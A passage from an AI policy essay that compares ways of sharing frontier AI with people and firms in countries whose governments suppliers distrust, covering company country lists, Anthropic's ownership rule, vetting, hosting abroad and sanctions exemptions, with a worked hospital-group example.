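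India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and one of the summit's themes was making AI resources available to more countries. The UN General Assembly has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which plans to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and again in New York in 2027. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the dialogue as a possible place to negotiate benefit sharing. Every UN member can speak there, which partly answers the complaint that supplier states make the rules alone, but the dialogue can't require anyone to supply chips or models.

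After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh attacked unequal access to them as "nuclear apartheid", a system in which five countries could legally keep weapons that they denied to everyone else. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did at least get a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. An AI agreement that let a few states build frontier models and offered the rest accounts that those states could close would be open to the same charge.

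But the charge is about inequality, and a limit that applied to everyone would also remove it. If the United States and China accepted the same ban on very large training runs as every other country, a government could no longer complain that others were allowed to build what it could not. It could still complain that they had built their laboratories and chip factories before the ban began.

### Do supporters of equal access practise it?

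China gives away more AI than most countries, because its companies publish the weights of some of the best open models, which people can use whatever their governments do. But it also uses the materials it controls for leverage, much as the United States uses chips. It has restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, and of the technology for processing them. In 2025 it extended some of these controls to goods made abroad with Chinese materials, then suspended several of the new measures for a year. Within China, companies need government approval to offer chatbots to the public, so Chinese citizens can't freely choose a foreign model.

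India, which once complained of nuclear apartheid, now helps decide what other countries may buy. It won an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules in 2008, and between 2016 and 2018 it joined three other groups that coordinate export controls on missiles, sensitive technology, and chemical and biological materials. Joining these groups seems to have satisfied India better than ending the export controls would have, though this doesn't prove that its complaint was insincere.

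The United States supported the 2024 resolution's call for a non-discriminatory environment, but less than two years later it ordered Anthropic to exclude all foreigners from two models. The companies' record is also mixed. Dennis and colleagues note that the first principle in OpenAI's charter is "broadly distributed benefits" and that Google DeepMind's stated mission is to make sure AI benefits everyone. Yet in January 2025 both OpenAI and Google refused to serve people in China, Russia and Iran, including people with no connection to their governments.

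## Can people and firms be given access without trusting their government?

A supplier that distrusts a government can still serve people and firms in that country. It could offer everyone ordinary AI services and restrict only the dangerous ones, vet each customer, keep the model in another country, or ban the country but exempt certain uses. Suppliers and governments already use parts of all four approaches.

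### Ordinary services for everyone

Under an unconditional minimum, a supplier would sell ordinary services, such as translation or summaries of medical records, to customers in any country, and would set conditions only on capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. A clinic would then keep its service whatever its government did, unless the clinic itself misused the service.

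Developers already have conduct rules that could support such a minimum. The prohibitions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) apply to every user and concern what people do with the models, so they don't rule out any industry. Uses that could hurt individuals, for instance in health or finance, have to meet extra requirements. If the company suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow the service or close the account.

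*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that many dangerous capabilities also have good uses, and proposes blocking only the misuse. This is hard when a hospital and a criminal both ask a model to find flaws in the same medical software, because the developer may have to answer both or refuse both.

Single-purpose applications avoid some of this difficulty, because a program that only reads X-rays is of little use to a hacker. Dennis and colleagues think donors could start immediately with low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious kinds of sharing.

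A developer could also publish the weights of an ordinary model, so that no government could take the minimum away. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers. Developers would share more capable models once they had shown that doing so was safe, and restrict models when there was a credible threat of misuse. But a developer that misjudged a model could not get the weights back.

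The limit on ordinary services could rise as open-weight models become more capable, since withholding abilities that those models already provide gives the supplier little leverage. Some open-weight models may have dangerous abilities too, but a hosted version with safeguards would be no more dangerous than the one anyone can download.

### The companies' country lists

The leading American developers don't offer a minimum of this kind. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* list where people may use each company's models. In the first half of 2026, both companies left out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Belarus and Venezuela.

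OpenAI also served 13 countries that Anthropic did not, including Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Yemen, Afghanistan and Myanmar. Both companies must follow American law, so that law alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic attributes its restrictions in general terms to legal, regulatory and security risks. Most of the 13 countries are poor and have had recent wars, and none is likely to build frontier models. Cheaper subscriptions would not help a clinic in Ethiopia if the company did not serve the country.

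The lists also restrict customers in other countries. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, a business and its users must follow Anthropic's policy on supported regions. A Danish hospital group that let a clinic in Ethiopia use its account would therefore break its contract with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already restricted access to Claude by location, but companies from China and other restricted countries had been using it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organisation controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever it operated. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

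Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if the people who work there object. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could use Claude to build something that ends up with the Chinese military, or train its own model on Claude's answers and compete with American companies. Denying such subsidiaries access has a security aim, but it also protects Anthropic's business by limiting competition.

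However, an Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China, called the rule the first formal public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. He expected a modest immediate commercial effect because many Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. The rule also covers companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect.

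The researcher Shunyu Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn and gave Anthropic's hostile statements about China as one of his main reasons. The rule can also exclude customers who are unlikely to help any army. If a Chinese company bought 51 percent of a hospital in Thailand, the hospital would lose access to Claude, even if the same doctors wanted to keep using it for the same patients.

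Anthropic restated the restrictions in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that they cover people in unsupported regions and companies registered there or controlled by people or organisations there. Employees of a Russian company can't use Claude for its work even if they live in Berlin. Meduza found that the list of countries had not changed since May, although several Russian outlets reported a new ban. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the update a clarification. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* linked the stricter enforcement to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

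A user's nationality is not one of these tests. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some people say they lost their accounts after proving their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Holders of Russian passports have made similar complaints. Anthropic may have closed some of these accounts because the users had previously logged in from China or Russia. These users would need a way to find out why and to appeal.

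### Vetting the organisation or user

A supplier can examine each applicant instead of excluding a whole country. If a hospital applies, for example, the supplier can check who owns it, what it wants to do with the model, how well it protects its accounts and which employees will use them. Project Glasswing and the White House's trusted-partner programme both select organisations. A firm that passes such checks gains access on its own record.

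Since 2007 the US government has vetted companies through its "validated end user" programme for exports, starting with companies in China. An approved company can receive specified goods at specified sites without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it keeps records and lets American officials inspect the sites. Officials from several departments must all agree to admit a company, but a majority can remove one. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened the programme to data centres that wanted advanced AI chips.

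The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had this approval for American equipment in their Chinese chip factories. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the approvals at the end of the year. It called the arrangement a loophole that gave foreign companies an advantage over American ones, but did not accuse either company of breaking the terms. A vetted company can therefore do everything the supplier asked and still lose its status because policy has changed.

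A vetted company's access still depends on its own government. American officials can visit a factory in China only if the Chinese government lets them in, so it can endanger a company's approval by refusing a visit. It could also take over an approved company's accounts, and the supplier would then have to close them even though the company had done nothing wrong.

Small organisations have more trouble passing the checks. A large bank can hire lawyers to document its owners and engineers to secure its accounts. A rural clinic might have to put more work into the application than the AI would save. A regional health charity could apply on behalf of many clinics and take responsibility for their conduct, but then they might all lose access because of one clinic's error.

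Suppliers may also make intermediaries do the checking. Since 20 November 2026, services that give their own customers direct access to OpenAI's models have needed OpenAI's approval. These services must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This lets OpenAI apply its conditions to users it has no contact with, but a service that could lose its whole business over one bad customer has reason to turn away anyone who looks risky.

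### Hosting the model in another country

A supplier worried that a government will seize chips or weights can keep both in a country it trusts and let customers connect over the internet. Many users already connect this way. For example, a Kenyan company's request to an American model may go to a data centre in Europe or the United States, so the Kenyan government never holds any part of the model.

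*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a joint project between the United States and its allies that could distribute its model in two ways. The project could run the model centrally and let users in every participating state connect to it, or send a copy to a licensed company in a participating state, which would serve users there. Inspectors would monitor the company to make sure it didn't pass the copy on or train dangerous abilities into it. Belfield compares this to checking that a nuclear power station doesn't divert uranium or plutonium. A licensed company could also serve customers in a country that had not joined, if the agreement allowed it.

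Egan recommends that the United States and its closest allies keep the computing power needed to train frontier models, while partners elsewhere get less powerful computing facilities. Washington would also promote useful applications abroad, partly so that other governments felt less need for frontier data centres of their own. A hospital would be content with this arrangement if the application worked, but a government that wanted to build models would not.

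Hosting a model abroad protects the model better than it protects the customer. The hospital's own government can block the connection, as Iran has done by cutting off the internet during protests. The host country's government can order the data centre to stop serving foreigners. If the developer is American, the US government can do so too. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals wherever they were. A hospital that bought chips would have much less to fear from either kind of order.

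Patient records also have to leave the country, which many health ministries restrict. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities with a warrant can demand data from an American company even if it stores the data abroad. Egan suggests promoting technology that keeps customers' data private, for example by encrypting it while the computer works on it. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, and a treaty gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. A similar treaty could protect patients' records, but it would need the consent of the hospital's government, which the supplier may distrust.

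### Exemptions, and the permitted business that companies refuse

A government can also impose a broad ban and exempt particular uses. The 1977 law behind most US sanctions does not let the president block personal messages that transfer nothing of value. Congress later exempted books, films and other information too. In September 2022, during protests in Iran, the US Treasury widened a licence so that companies could offer Iranians more internet services, including cloud services and video calls. That December the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian work from the asset freezes in its sanctions.

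An exemption lets a company serve someone but doesn't require it to. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profit groups, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers and extra fees made aid slower and more expensive. These problems were much more common than closed accounts, which affected about 6 percent.

Medical suppliers have refused permitted business too. The Swedish company Mölnlycke, which makes dressings for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear, stopped supplying Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. Human Rights Watch reported that the company's decision covered even business that the sanctions exempted. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack mistakenly closed the accounts of some users in Canada and elsewhere because they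 had once connected from Iran. It later apologised.

It can be rational for a company to refuse business that the law permits. Suppose an AI supplier would make $2,000 a year from a hospital in a sanctioned country, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that serving it will lead to a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so the supplier turns the hospital away, even though serving it would almost certainly be legal. If officials promised not to punish honest mistakes, and the supplier then lowered its estimate of the risk to 1 in 10,000, the expected fine would fall to $1,000 and serving the hospital would become worthwhile. Such a promise might help the hospital more than a longer list of permitted uses would.

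Neither OpenAI's list nor Anthropic's contains an exception for hospitals or aid organisations. The Treasury's licence for Iran might not solve this, because it is meant for communication, and an AI model that reads X-rays is not obviously a communication service. A government that wanted the exemption to work could approve named services in advance. It could also make serving hospitals a condition of a developer's export licences, so that refusing hospitals also carried a risk.

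### The Oxford framework

Adan and colleagues propose a broader way to combine access with restrictions. Their framework, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety".

How much access conflicts with safety depends on what a supplier shares. Giving money to a health service spreads no dangerous capability directly. Training engineers is somewhat riskier because they can use their skills for other purposes. Sharing a frontier model's weights may defeat the safety aim altogether. A supplier following the framework could therefore start with money and ordinary services, and ask for more safeguards as it moved towards chips and weights.

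The framework also covers what poorer states need to be ready for AI. A working regulator and good internet connections make access safer and more useful. But if suppliers made readiness a condition of access, a well-run private hospital would have to wait for its government. Suppliers could avoid this by asking a government only for what the particular service needs. A hospital that wants to use AI to summarize records, for example, needs an internet connection and a data-protection policy, which it can write itself.

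Medicine offers a partial precedent for widening access to AI through licences. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests patent pools and open licences with safeguards. In a patent pool, companies offer their patents together, so a local manufacturer can get permission to use them from one place. Pools helped spread affordable drugs, and AI developers could similarly license local companies to adapt their models for health care. But this raises a safety problem that drugs don't, because a local company could retrain a model to do something else. The developer would have to keep hosting the model or find a way to check how the company had changed it.

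### One hospital group under each design

Suppose a private group runs 12 hospitals in a country whose government has refused a safety agreement because it wants to train a frontier model without inspections. The group wants a hosted model to summarise patient records, a frontier model to find flaws in its software, and two servers, with eight AI chips each, so it can keep working during an internet outage.

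If the country were on Anthropic's unsupported list, the group could not use Claude at all. Private ownership would not help, because the hospitals are in that country and the company is registered there. A foreign subsidiary would not help either, because the group would control it. The four designs would treat the hospitals differently.

| Design | What the group could use | Who could interrupt it | What the government would still gain by joining |
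|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional minimum | Record summaries | The supplier or its government; the home government, by blocking the internet | Frontier models and chips |
| Vetting | Whatever the supplier approves, possibly all three | The supplier, by withdrawing approval; the home government, by refusing inspectors or taking over accounts | Access for everyone who has not passed |
| Hosting abroad | Summaries and perhaps the frontier model, but no servers | The supplier, its government, the host country or the home government | Chips and weights |
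| Medical exemption | Summaries, plus security tools and servers if they count as medical | Any company in the supply chain that refuses; officials who narrow the exemption | Nearly all access outside health care |

Under the minimum, the group gets its summaries without applying, but its software remains exposed to attackers with better models. The supplier could reduce that danger by scanning the hospitals' software for them and sending repairs. With vetting, the group could use the frontier model directly. The supplier might approve six named security staff, check their identities and limit their use of it to the group's own systems. If intelligence officers then demanded a password, the supplier could close those six accounts and keep providing the summaries.

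The request for servers is the hardest to grant. Sixteen chips could not train a frontier model in any useful time, but if hundreds of companies each received a similar number, the government could seize them and assemble a large cluster. A supplier could approve the hospitals' servers, count all such sales in the country and stop while the total is still too small for dangerous training. Hosting the AI abroad avoids the risk of seizure because no chips are supplied, but the hospitals lose access whenever the connection fails.

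The comparison of incentives below uses the earlier country whose outside option is worth 2 units a year. The values that each exception adds are invented.

| What people and firms get while their government stays out | Outside option | Surplus from joining | Exclusion needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | More than 1.2 years |
| A medical exemption only | 2.5 | 4.5 | More than 1.3 years |
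| Ordinary services for everyone | 4 | 3 | More than 2 years |
| Ordinary services, plus frontier models for vetted hospitals and banks | 5 | 2 | More than 3 years |
| The same, plus frontier models for vetted exporters | 6 | 1 | More than 6 years |

If the supplier makes an exception only for hospitals, the government's decision barely changes. The supplier keeps its leverage until it has made exceptions for most of the economy.

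Exceptions for exporters may also weaken a government's incentive to join, an effect not shown in the table. South Korean manufacturers had a reason to want their government to comply with the Montreal Protocol, as firms in grey-listed countries do with their own governments. An exporter that has its own approval no longer needs its government to join, and may even prefer that it stay out so that domestic competitors remain without frontier models. A supplier that wants domestic pressure on the government would therefore approve hospitals and power companies but refuse exporters, even though the exporters may have had no more say in the government's decision than the hospitals did.
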